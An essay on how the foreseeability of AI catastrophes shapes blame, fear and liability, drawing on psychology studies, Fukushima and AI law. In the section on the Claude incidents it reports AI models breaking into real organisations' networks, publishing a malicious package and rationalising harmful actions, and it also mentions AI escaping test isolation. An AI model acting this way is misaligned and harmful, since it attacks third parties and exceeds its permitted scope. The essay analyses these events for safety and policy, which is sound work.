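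Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, tested foreseeability more directly. They described sequences of events that ended badly and asked people how far each event was a cause of the outcome and how much blame it deserved. Their second experiment varied whether an action was intentional and how foreseeable its result was. People rated actions with highly foreseeable results as more blameworthy and more of a cause. Xiao and colleagues later re-ran this experiment and published all their data and materials.

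Foreseeability affects people's judgments of cause, which is odd, because whether a driver could have foreseen a crash makes no difference to what made the car leave the road. The psychologist Mark Alicke's explanation, the culpable control model, is that people react to a bad outcome by wanting to blame someone, and this colours their view of what that person did. Lagnado and Channon think their results fit this model better than Kelly Shaver's rival theory, in which people work out who caused the harm before deciding who deserves blame.

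*Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm* (2010) reports a different result. Ratings of causal impact predicted how much people blamed each person in a case of negligence, but ratings of control and foreseeability did not. The two findings may be compatible. If foreseeability makes an action look more like a cause, as Lagnado and Channon found, the causal ratings would reflect some of its influence on blame.

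Blame also depends on who else was involved. In the ignored warning, a small group started the outbreak using the managers' model. Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, studied how people divide responsibility between someone who instigates a crime and someone who carries it out. In one story, Adam tells Ben to attack Veronica, and she dies of her injuries. Ninety British participants gave Ben about 54% of the blame and Adam about 46%.

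The researchers then compared direct and indirect harms, using 256 people and three stories. In the indirect version of the first story, Veronica survives the attack with a damaged leg, and later dies when the injury makes her fall down the stairs. Participants thought the indirect harms were harder to foresee. They also judged both attackers to be less of a cause and less deserving of punishment, but did not clearly blame them less. Cheung and colleagues measured foreseeability but did not control it, so the lighter punishment may have had another cause, such as the longer chain of events.

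Intentions made more difference. In a third study, people judged Adam more leniently than Ben when Adam wanted Ben only to "rough up" Veronica, but judged the two about equally when Adam wanted her dead.

The managers wanted profit, not an outbreak, so many people would probably blame the attackers more. The comparison is loose because Adam asked for an attack and the managers didn't. But Lagnado and Channon also found that people blamed later events in a sequence more than earlier ones. The overnight-ability case involves no attacker. Some people might blame the developer heavily because they can find nobody else to blame, even if they accept that it could not have known.

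### Whether people believe that a developer was careful

The developer would also have to convince people that it took care. In *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) used a story about Peter Garmess, who comes home, hears noises upstairs, and kills a person he takes for a burglar. The person is a burglar in one version and an innocent friend of the family in the other. When Alicke and a colleague tested this story in 1989, people rated Garmess's blame at 3.61 out of 10 for killing the burglar and 5.78 for killing the friend, although he knew the same things in both versions.

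Philosophers call this moral luck, because people judge someone by things outside his control. Nobes and colleagues suspected that the outcome was changing people's opinion of how careful Garmess had been. They asked 300 people to rate how negligent he was and how much blame he deserved, and varied whether he used a baseball bat or a gun. People rated him as more negligent when he had killed the friend. They also blamed him more if they thought he was negligent, and these judgments of negligence accounted for most of the outcome's effect on blame.

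Punishment followed a different pattern in a second experiment with 241 people, which varied whether Garmess was armed and whether the person upstairs was harmed. Harm had a strong effect on punishment that perceived negligence couldn't explain. People usually chose a severe sentence only if they thought Garmess had been negligent and someone had been harmed.

An earlier study by Nobes and Martin shows how much an outcome can affect punishment. In the study's story, a driver steers her car through a pile of leaves. When the leaves hid some sticks, 3.1% of participants wanted to jail her, compared with 79.8% when they hid two children. Participants also thought her just as negligent when the story didn't mention how carefully she drove as when it described her as negligent.

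People tend to assume that an accident was somebody's fault until they learn otherwise. If an AI system gained an ability overnight and killed 10,000 people with it, someone who knew only the death toll would probably think the developer had been careless. Learning that the system had passed every known test might change that person's mind, though it might also raise doubts about the tests. People therefore assign blame according to how foreseeable they think a disaster was, and hindsight bias (the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how predictable it was) may make it seem more foreseeable.

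Alicke might reply that Nobes and colleagues have cause and effect backwards. On his account, people first feel that Garmess deserves blame for killing a friend, then call him negligent to justify the feeling. Perceived negligence would then correlate with blame without causing it. Either way, a developer can't rely on the public to separate what the developer could have foreseen from what happened.

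### Accidents as signals

Other researchers have studied why an accident frightens people who were nowhere near it. Some analysts had proposed that the cost to society of an accident that kills $N$ people is proportional to

$$N^{\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is greater than 1, one big accident harms society more than many small ones with the same total number of deaths. With $\alpha = 1.2$, for example, an accident that kills 100 people does about 251 units of harm, while 100 accidents that each kill one person do 100 units altogether.

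In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) argued that no formula based only on the number of deaths is good enough. They asked people to choose between a safety rule that would save more lives on average and one aimed at preventing large accidents. Over 70% chose the rule that would save more lives. When the death toll was uncertain, support for the rule against large accidents rose from under 30% to about 43%.

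Uncertainty made more people want protection from large accidents, which resembles the ambiguity aversion of Ellsberg's bettors. But even under uncertainty, most people did not choose that protection over saving more lives. This counts against the idea that the public will always sacrifice ordinary safety to avoid a catastrophe.

A formula based on deaths also can't explain why one of two equally deadly disasters would frighten people more. The disasters with the ignored warning and the overnight ability each killed 10,000 people, so they are equally bad under the formula whatever the value of $\alpha$. Slovic and his colleagues thought the difference came from an accident's signal value as a warning of other dangers. When 21 women rated ten accidents, their worry followed signal value rather than the number of deaths.

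That sample was tiny, but the researchers followed it with a study of 30 hazards. People judged how strongly an accident involving each hazard would warn society that similar or worse accidents might happen. This signal value tended to be highest for hazards that people found both dreadful and poorly understood. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic contrasts a train wreck, which may kill many people without much effect on society, with a small accident at a nuclear reactor or genetic engineering laboratory. People understand trains, but they may take the small accident as a sign of much worse to come.

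An accident can do most of its damage through what people conclude from it. Slovic's main example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. It killed nobody at the time, but it increased public opposition to nuclear power and led to stricter and more expensive regulation.

Such alarm can be reasonable. If people learn from an accident that a technology is more dangerous than they thought, they have a reason to give that danger more priority, whereas they learn little from a crash on an icy road.

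A foreseeable disaster can also have signal value. Once people learned that the managers had read their testers' report and released the model anyway, they would wonder which other companies were ignoring similar reports. They would also see that a company may release a model whether or not it passes its tests. From the overnight ability, they would learn that the tests can miss something deadly. Which of these frightened people more might depend on whether they had previously trusted the tests or the companies.

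### Dread and the unknown

To describe what people fear about different hazards, Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of activities and technologies on qualities such as how new, how deadly and how easy to control they were. Many of these ratings rose and fell together. For example, people usually thought that the hazards they considered uncontrollable might also kill many people at once. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding ratings that vary together, to reduce the ratings to two main scores.

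One score, "dread", is high for hazards that people find frightening, uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, usually fatal, and unfair in whom they harm. The other, "unknown", is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects, or poorly understood by science. Handguns scored high on dread and low on unknown, microwave ovens were the reverse, and nuclear power scored high on both.

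The unknown score is the closer of the two to unpredictability, but the dread score better predicted how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Unpredictability alone therefore doesn't necessarily make people fear a technology. Many people, for example, were content to buy microwave ovens without understanding them. Experts instead judged risk mostly by how many people a hazard was likely to kill in a year.

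The two scores suit some dangers better than others. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) used nine of these ratings to study American attitudes to Covid-19, mpox (formerly called monkeypox), and the vaccines against each. Ratings of catastrophic impact, fatal consequences and dread grouped together for all four subjects, as did ratings of how little the public and scientists knew. But for two of the four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third group. So for some hazards, how much people dread a risk is a separate question from whether they chose it and can control it.

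That third group could matter for AI. In both invented disasters, foreseen or not, the victims had not agreed to the risk and could do nothing about it. If this kind of exposure worries people separately from dread and from the unknown, it would raise their alarm about both disasters equally.

### What people fear about AI

AI seems likely to score high on both dread and the unknown, since it is new, few people understand how it works, and its critics warn of catastrophe. Recent surveys are closer to Slovic's approach than to his two scores. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts on AI for *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024). Each participant saw 15 of 71 short scenarios, which ranged from AI creating many jobs to AI considering humans a threat. Participants rated how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky, how useful,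 and how good or bad overall.

The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. In judging whether a development was good or bad, the public weighted its risks about half as heavily as its benefits, and the experts about a third as heavily. The gap resembles the one Slovic found between experts and the public, but it may have other causes, since people who think AI is useful and safe are probably more likely to make a career of it.

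Brauner and colleagues did not ask about dread or how well people understood each danger, so their results can't place AI on Slovic's two scores. The results also can't show whether people were more worried by scenarios they found hard to foresee. Someone who rates an event as unlikely doesn't expect it but must still be able to imagine it, and researchers can't ask people to rate a scenario that nobody has described.

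The evidence also suggests that, before harm occurs, people don't worry most about the strangest dangers. The DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities, describes three online experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were more concerned about immediate problems, such as job losses and discrimination, than about AI threatening humanity, and stayed concerned about them even after reading dramatic warnings. In a University of Zurich report, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones.

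These results are compatible with Slovic's because his participants judged accidents that had happened or that they were asked to imagine happening, while Hoes and Gilardi asked about possible dangers. Until it strikes, people can't worry specifically about a danger no one has described, but afterwards it may worry them far more than a familiar one. If public concern determines safety spending, undescribed dangers will probably get too little money before a disaster and perhaps too much just after one.

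### Testing the two disasters directly

People tend to feel more regret and alarm when harm is unexpected, and to assign more blame when it was foreseeable. The evidence is firmest for blame, because the studies of regret mostly varied whether someone had broken a habit. These tendencies would explain how someone could be more frightened by the overnight ability but angrier about the ignored warning. But none of these researchers varied whether an AI catastrophe could have been foreseen, so applying their findings to the two disasters is a guess based on smaller and different harms.

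In a direct test, everyone would read about the same AI company and the same 10,000 deaths. One group would read that the managers knew of the danger. Another would read that they didn't know, but could have found out with a cheap test. A third would read that independent experts had searched for dangers beforehand and nobody had described this one. Each story would need two versions, one where somebody could have prevented the disaster and one where nobody could, for six in total, because people may otherwise assume that an unforeseeable disaster was unpreventable.

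The versions would need to match in everything except foreseeability. In this comparison, one disaster has attackers and the other doesn't, and Cheung's results suggest that attackers would change how much people blame the company. The researchers should leave the attackers out or include them in every version. They should also describe how careful the company was, because readers will otherwise assume it was negligent.

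Most participants should read only one version of the story, since side-by-side comparisons can exaggerate the difference. A smaller group could read two, to measure that effect. Everyone should answer separate questions about how bad the outcome was, how much blame and punishment the company deserves, what the victims' families should receive, and how worried they are about another disaster, because a single question about which disaster is "worse" would mix these together. The researchers should also ask how foreseeable and preventable the disaster seemed, to check that participants had accepted the story.

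Such a study might need many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, researchers need roughly

$$n = \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each. For an effect as large as the average exceptionality effect, 0.60, that is about 44 people. For one as small as the 0.09 that Kutscher and Feldman found for compensation, it is nearly 2,000, or about 12,000 for all six versions. A small study that found no difference in how people rated the outcomes would therefore not show that they thought them equally bad.

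To help explain the answers, the researchers could also tell half the participants that investigators had found the cause of the disaster and made a repeat impossible. If people thought the unpredictable disaster worse only when it might happen again, they would be judging the remaining danger. If they still thought it worse when nothing like it could happen again, fear of another disaster couldn't be the reason.

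## Judging foreseeability after the event

All three views depend on a way to tell a foreseeable catastrophe from an unpredictable one. People who condemn the managers in the ignored warning have to show that the managers could have known what would happen, and people who fear surprises have to show that past disasters were surprises. A consequentialist needs the same history to estimate how many dangers a little more effort would reveal. People usually settle these questions after a disaster, when they already know how it ended.

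### How knowing the outcome changes judgment

Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) showed how hard it is to set aside knowledge of the outcome. Fischhoff gave students a short account of the fighting between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible endings. One group estimated the probability of each ending without knowing which had occurred. He told each of four other groups that a different ending had occurred, then asked them how likely each of the four had been, based on the evidence in the account.

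| Ending | Average probability from the group told nothing | Average probability from the group told that this ending occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

At most one of the four groups had been told the true ending, yet each rated the ending it was given as more likely than the uninformed group did, by about 18 percentage points on average. The students also changed their minds about which facts in the account mattered. In later experiments, people who knew the ending still set the probabilities too high when Fischhoff asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, or to guess how uninformed students had answered.

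In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski found the same tendency in a legal setting. They asked some participants to imagine a hearing at which a city was deciding whether to pay to staff a drawbridge through the winter as a precaution against flooding. Only 24% thought a flood likely enough to justify the expense. Others read matching evidence as jurors in a lawsuit after a flood, and 57% of them found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Warning a third group about hindsight made no significant difference.

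Some of this change of mind is reasonable. Suppose an engineer thinks the bridge has either a 1% or a 10% chance of causing a flood this year, and finds the two figures equally plausible. Her overall estimate is 5.5%. If the flood comes, the higher figure becomes ten times as plausible as the lower one, and her estimate should rise to about 9.2%. The flood is evidence of how dangerous the bridge was. But the city didn't have that evidence when it decided, so it would be unfair to blame the city for ignoring it.

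Outcome bias is a related error, in which people judge a decision by how it turned out. *Investigators are human too* (Lea, Budworth and colleagues, 2025) tested for it with three fictional hospital accidents: a fall, a problem with an X-ray, and a wrong dose. The 212 participants read about each accident and what an investigation had found. The events and findings were the same in every version, but the patient came to little or no harm in some, suffered severe harm in others, and died in the rest.

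When the patient died, participants held the staff more responsible (3.25 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.99 when there was little or no harm) and thought an investigation more important (4.73 compared with 4.09). They chose punitive recommendations 67 times after a death and 42 times after little or no harm. People with expertise in patient safety assigned less responsibility overall, and the outcome affected them less. Even so, 24% of them chose a punitive recommendation after a death, compared with 15% after little or no harm. These percentages are rough because the study included 41 such experts.

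Participants rated the accidents about 4 out of 5 for avoidability whether or not the patient died, possibly because everyone had read an investigation's findings. Once an investigator has set out how an accident happened, each step looks like a point where somebody could have stopped it. A good inquiry into the overnight ability might make that disaster look avoidable too.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the northeast coast of Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. The water flooded the emergency generators and batteries, and three reactors melted down. Over the next 14 years, an official inquiry and several courts reached opposite conclusions about whether anyone could have foreseen the disaster.

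The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had made several estimates of the largest tsunami the plant might face. The table uses figures from the US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014).

| Date | Basis of the estimate | Height of the tsunami at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–72 | A tsunami from Chile in 1960 | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | A method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 m |
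| 2008 | A magnitude 8.2 earthquake on the Japan Trench, a deep fault offshore | 8.4–10.2 m |
| 2008 | A model of the Jogan tsunami of the year 869 | 8.7–9.2 m |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer data on tides and the sea floor | 6.1 m |

Water can climb higher on land than the height of the wave. In 2008, TEPCO calculated that water from the trench earthquake would reach 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site. In 2011, the water reached 15.5 metres.

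TEPCO had acted on the lower estimates, raising the plant's seawater pumps after those of 2002 and 2009. In response to the 2008 calculations, it asked the civil engineers' society for more research, which was due to produce a new method in 2013. TEPCO staff later told the National Research Council's committee that there was no record of an earthquake of about magnitude 8 off Fukushima, and that nobody had established where the Jogan tsunami began. They added that government agencies had not expected a large tsunami to start off that coast, although a government research body had said that the magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. A TEPCO spokesman told Nuclear Engineering International that the company had made the trial calculation voluntarily and "without reasonable wave source models".

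The committee found TEPCO's lack of urgency puzzling, because the company was responding quickly to new information about earthquakes. After an earthquake in 2007, it built an earthquake-resistant emergency centre at the plant and installed a fire-fighting system that could also pump water into the reactors, both of which helped in 2011.

The 2008 calculation looks better in hindsight than it was, because the match between 15.7 and 15.5 metres is partly a coincidence. The real earthquake released about 16 times as much energy as the one TEPCO had modelled. A government hazard map from 2009 gave a 30–40% chance that the fault in that region would rupture within ten years, but with a magnitude of only about 7.7. The seismologists Kagan and Jackson argued in 2013 that a magnitude 9 earthquake shouldn't have surprised anyone, since four had struck similar faults in the previous century, but they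 were writing after the event. Other researchers had pointed out in 2007 and 2008 that such earthquakes could happen on any fault of this type, which is better evidence of what TEPCO could have known.

Other companies' actions before the event are also good evidence of what was foreseeable. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi, but its builders had put it 14.8 metres above the reference level. The 13-metre tsunami didn't flood the main site, and all three reactors shut down safely. This shows that a company on the same coast could prepare for a larger tsunami than TEPCO did, without knowing what would happen in 2011. It doesn't prove that TEPCO was careless, because Onagawa's builders might have been unusually cautious or had an easier site.

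Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, to investigate the Fukushima nuclear accident. In its 2012 report, Kurokawa called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". The commission found that TEPCO, the plant's operator, and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power.

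Most of the courts disagreed. Prosecutors charged three former TEPCO executives with negligence over the deaths of 44 people, mainly sick and elderly evacuees. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, ruling that they could not have foreseen the earthquake and tsunami, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*. A higher court agreed in 2023. The charges against one executive ended when he died while the case was before the Supreme Court. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the court upheld the other two acquittals on 5 March 2025.

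The civil cases were less consistent. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the government was not liable to the victims, according to the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center's *News Watch*. The majority reasoned that the real tsunami was so much larger than the predicted one that a seawall designed for the prediction would probably have failed. That argument is about whether the government could have prevented the disaster, so it would hold even if the government had foreseen a tsunami.

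A month later, in a shareholder suit, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay 13.32 trillion yen ($97 billion, according to Fortune, 2022). The presiding judge found that they had failed to prepare properly for a tsunami. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025 (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, 2025). It held that the executives "cannot be found to have had this foreseeability" before the earthquake (Taipei Times, 2025).

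These judges and commissioners had much the same documents but did not all answer the same question. The commission assessed organisations, while the criminal courts had to be sure that particular people were guilty. They also considered different precautions. The criminal court of 2019 thought that only shutting down the plant would certainly have prevented the accident, so it asked whether the 2008 estimate was reliable enough to justify a shutdown. The civil court of 2022 considered cheaper measures, such as making the buildings watertight, and a less reliable warning can justify a cheaper measure. The National Research Council's committee also suggested sealing entrances and moving generators higher. It added that these steps might not have been enough but could have given the operators more time.

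### A prediction in chapter 22

Forecasters who write about AI have argued over a less deadly surprise, the way companies released early general-purpose AI. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a LessWrong post, notes that older discussions of AI risk spent a lot of time on whether a superhuman system locked in an isolated computer could escape to the internet. Companies instead connected much weaker systems to the internet themselves because it was profitable. The author thinks people could have predicted this, and could then have started earlier on safety tests that would trigger an industry-wide slowdown.

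The author admits that this might be hindsight bias, but suggests a specific mistake, forecasting one trend well and forgetting that people will react to it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the author expected countries without lockdowns to do much worse than countries with them, and overlooked how many people would stay home anyway once hospitals filled up. A forecaster can look for this mistake in advance by imagining the predicted world in detail and checking whether people in it behave strangely. For example, it would be strange for companies to own profitable chatbots but keep them off the internet.

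The post's author also thinks it would have been too much to expect anyone to describe today's language models before OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. But the author thinks that at some point between then and the release of GPT-3 in 2020, people could have foreseen that a chatbot would suddenly make the public aware of AI's progress.

One reader, apparently the researcher Kaj Sotala, replied that this had long been one of his default scenarios. Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that companies would have financial reasons to deploy better and better narrow AI systems until one became general. In a 2018 book chapter, Sotala drew a diagram showing that escape was only one of the ways an AI could get out, and that an AI wouldn't need to escape if its owners released it. Another reader complained, "You hid it in chapter 22 of a book!" This reader had bought the book and read a good part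 of it, but hadn't reached that chapter.

If foreseeability requires only that someone could have described the general course of events, Sotala's reply is decisive, though he admits that he missed some details, such as the wide release of large pre-trained models. However, his chapter was much easier to find once people knew what to look for, because a reader in 2018 would have had hundreds of scenarios to choose from. The better reason to call this development foreseeable is that it followed from ordinary commercial motives, which any forecaster could have considered without reading Sotala.

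### The Claude incidents

In late July 2026, Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into the real computer systems of three organisations during cybersecurity exercises, and it had to ask what it could have foreseen about its own tests. It published its first account in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth incident and revised its explanation in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

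In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional organisation's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open. In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The program was available for less than an hour, and 15 real systems installed it.

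Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built the exercises, could have foreseen the open connection when they ran the tests, although neither knew about it. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the test logs as they came in, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. These are routine precautions, like the moorings on the Buffalo River, and the companies could have taken them without imagining a PyPI attack.

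Anthropic could foresee the models' behaviour only in part. It had already published examples of two tendencies it calls recklessness and biased reasoning (explaining away evidence that an action is harmful). In a business test, for instance, Claude Fable 5 had rationalised fixing prices after earlier calling it unethical. But Anthropic concedes that its tests before release "did not anticipate" the incidents or reveal misalignment this severe. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its intended limits.

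The organisations that Claude broke into had the least chance of foreseeing it. They could hardly have expected to be attacked during an AI company's safety test, though Claude got in with basic techniques that any hacker might have used, such as exploiting weak passwords. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

The danger also became easier to foresee during July. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days later and found the three incidents within another day. Since the search was so quick, looking earlier would probably have taken little effort too. However, this first search missed the fourth incident, which had happened in January.

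One decision from the training of Mythos 5 shows how hindsight could affect a judgment about Anthropic. The company trained one version of the model on tasks meant to teach appropriate limits, such as accepting failure when a task was impossible, and a second version without these tasks. The second version did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the tasks made a model lazy. Anthropic released the second version. It now calls this a mistake that came from "imperfect information", because later experiments found that such tasks reduce biased reasoning.

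A juror who heard about the break-ins first might think Anthropic removed safety training to please its customers, while someone who saw only the pre-release test results might think the choice reasonable. A fair judge would also ask how much the later experiments cost and whether Anthropic could have run them earlier.

The revised explanation also changed what someone would have needed to foresee. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since Claude had apparently taken the real internet for a simulation. In September it gave more weight to misalignment. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model still acted harmfully unless the evidence was unambiguous. A network engineer could have foreseen the open connection, but foreseeing the model's harmful actions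 would have taken a specialist in model behaviour. Anthropic is assessing its own foresight, and has commissioned an independent investigation from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems.

### Negligence and the reward for not looking

Whether a harm was foreseeable can decide who pays for it. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, ruling on a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, gave the best-known test of negligence. Someone is negligent for not taking a precaution if

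$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the accident without it, and $L$ the loss the accident would cause. Suppose a precaution costs \$1 million and would prevent a loss of \$100 million. If the accident had a 0.5% chance, the expected loss was \$500,000 and the company was entitled to skip the precaution. If jurors who know about the accident think its chance was 2%, the expected loss becomes \$2 million and the company looks negligent. The test also helps to explain the Fukushima rulings, because shutting down a power station has a far higher $B$ than sealing its doors.

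Hindsight makes negligence law harsher on careful companies than it should be. The law can also be too lenient on companies that avoid looking for dangers, because it covers only harm that a company could reasonably have foreseen. Courts can hold a company liable for what it should have discovered, but the victims have to prove that a test nobody ran would have revealed the danger.

Most people don't think choosing not to look is much of an excuse. In *The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility*, Kovacevic, Bonalumi and Heintz (2024) found that participants assigned about as much responsibility to people who had passed up an easy chance to learn about a harm as to people who knew about it. They assigned less responsibility when the information was hard to get. A developer could argue that information about an advanced model's dangers is always hard to get.

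Strict liability removes the reward for ignorance by making a developer pay for the harm its system causes, however careful it was. The developer therefore has a strong reason to find dangers early. But it also pays for accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented, so it might abandon a useful product whose benefits go mostly to other people. Strict liability also does little about the largest disasters. If a company worth \$5 billion causes \$500 billion of damage, it goes bankrupt after paying 1% of the bill, and its owners lose no more than they would have in a \$5 billion disaster.

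The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wants courts or legislatures to treat the training and release of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, which already carries strict liability. He would also let courts award punitive damages when a system causes a smaller harm that showed a risk of a much larger one, even if nobody acted maliciously or recklessly. Developers might also have to carry insurance.

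Weil's idea is to charge a company for the catastrophe before it happens, while there is still a company to charge. Suppose a model has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing \$10 trillion of harm, which makes an expected loss of \$100 million. If it also has a 10% chance of a small failure of the same kind, the extra damages after a small failure should be

$$\frac{\$100\text{ million}}{0.1} = \$1\text{ billion}$$

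The developer then faces an expected cost of \$100 million, the same as the harm it is risking.

A court would still have to estimate the 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that never happened, just after an accident that would make jurors think it more likely. If the small failure caused \$10 million of damage, the award would be 100 times the actual loss. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual loss would be constitutional, though Weil's awards have a different purpose from those it was considering. Companies would also have a strong motive to hide small failures that reveal large dangers.

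Other lawyers and policy writers prefer different rules. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), Bryan Choi argues for a negligence rule because it directs attention to the people who build and manage AI systems. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, proposed in 2025 that private bodies overseen by the government should certify developers, and that certification should protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This would reward developers for looking for risks, provided the certifiers checked for the right ones.

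Strict liability would not end arguments about foreseeability either. The American Law Institute's widely cited summary of accident law counts an activity as abnormally dangerous only if it creates "a foreseeable and highly significant risk" of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Courts don't require anyone to have foreseen the exact accident, but a developer could argue that a completely new kind of harm wasn't one of the risks that made its activity dangerous.

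### Foreseeability in AI legislation

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law defines its central term, "catastrophic risk", as a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than \$1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

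The largest developers must publish how they assess and reduce these risks, and the state can fine them up to \$1 million for a violation. SB 53 doesn't give victims a general right to compensation, so the word "foreseeable" mainly affects which risks companies have to look for. The ignored warning would fall within the definition, but the overnight ability might not, at least until someone had described it. This limit is hard to avoid because developers have to follow the law before a disaster, and they can't assess a risk that no one has described. But the definition doesn't specify who must be able to foresee the risk, or with how much effort, so a company could read it as covering only the risks it already knows about.

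The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The Claude incidents seem to fit that description, since the models attacked outside organisations and Anthropic hadn't intended them to. "Unintended" is a different standard from "unforeseeable", because a developer can foresee that its model might attack a stranger's computer and still not intend the attack.

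In early December 2026 the bill was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, far from becoming law. Most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it passed, and it would leave stronger state laws in place. Whether the liability clause removes developers' incentive not to look for risks will depend on its final wording, especially on whether a developer can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care.

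### Writing predictions down

The obvious remedy for hindsight bias is to record predictions before the outcome is known, because people's memories of their predictions are unreliable. In 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of events during President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

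Before each release, a developer could record which failures it expects, how likely they are, and which tests it decided not to run because of the cost. After an accident, investigators could give that record to experts who didn't know what had happened, along with records from releases that went well. If the experts couldn't tell which release had gone wrong, the developer would have a good defence. Such experts would be hard to find after a famous disaster, but easier to find after most accidents, which aren't widely known.

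Written predictions are useful only if people can later agree on whether they came true. In the discussion of Sotala's chapter, a reader gave more than even odds that the first software slightly smarter than humans would be "relatively safe and highly controllable", because it would have no body and people could unplug it. The reader then added that there might never be a clear moment when such an AI first existed, and that "safe" still allowed for some local disasters. With those qualifications, people scoring the prediction in 2030 could disagree in good faith about whether it came true.

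A written warning also doesn't show that anyone should have believed it. TEPCO had its 2008 calculation on file, but the courts disagreed about whether it was reliable enough to act on. If analysts publish 1,000 warnings and one comes true, people will remember that one and ask why nobody listened. To judge whether it had deserved attention, a regulator would need to check how many of the other 999 had seemed equally convincing.

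Companies may also avoid writing down the failures they expect, because under negligence law a frank list helps the victims' lawyers. Legislators could reduce this problem by letting developers file predictions confidentially, or by treating a thorough file as evidence of care. But they would have to stop companies from using this protection to excuse releasing a model they knew to be dangerous.

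A developer can't list a scenario that nobody has thought of, but it can predict how many serious failures over the next year will be missing from its list, then compare that prediction with the actual number.

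## How much AI risk lies in scenarios nobody has described

A developer can forecast how many failures its own list will miss in a year, but a regulator would like a similar estimate for AI as a whole. If most of the danger lies in scenarios nobody has described, working through a list of known dangers will leave most of it unaddressed. The figures in the earlier budget example, a 3% chance for undescribed dangers and 2% for the described one, were invented. Researchers have looked for better figures by asking experts for their judgment, estimating how often safety arguments are wrong, counting new kinds of accident, and writing down as many scenarios as they can.

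The answer also depends on when the question is asked. In 1900, a list of threats to humanity would not have included nuclear war. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, 31 years before anyone built one. Someone may likewise describe some of today's undescribed AI scenarios before they can happen, so the share of the danger that is undescribed today is probably larger than the share of future disasters that will surprise everyone.

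### Expert judgment

The best-known figure comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord estimated the chance that various dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. He put the chance at about one in ten for "unaligned" AI and about one in 30 for unforeseen human-made risks. He also gave engineered pandemics about one in 30, and nuclear war and climate change about one in 1,000 each.

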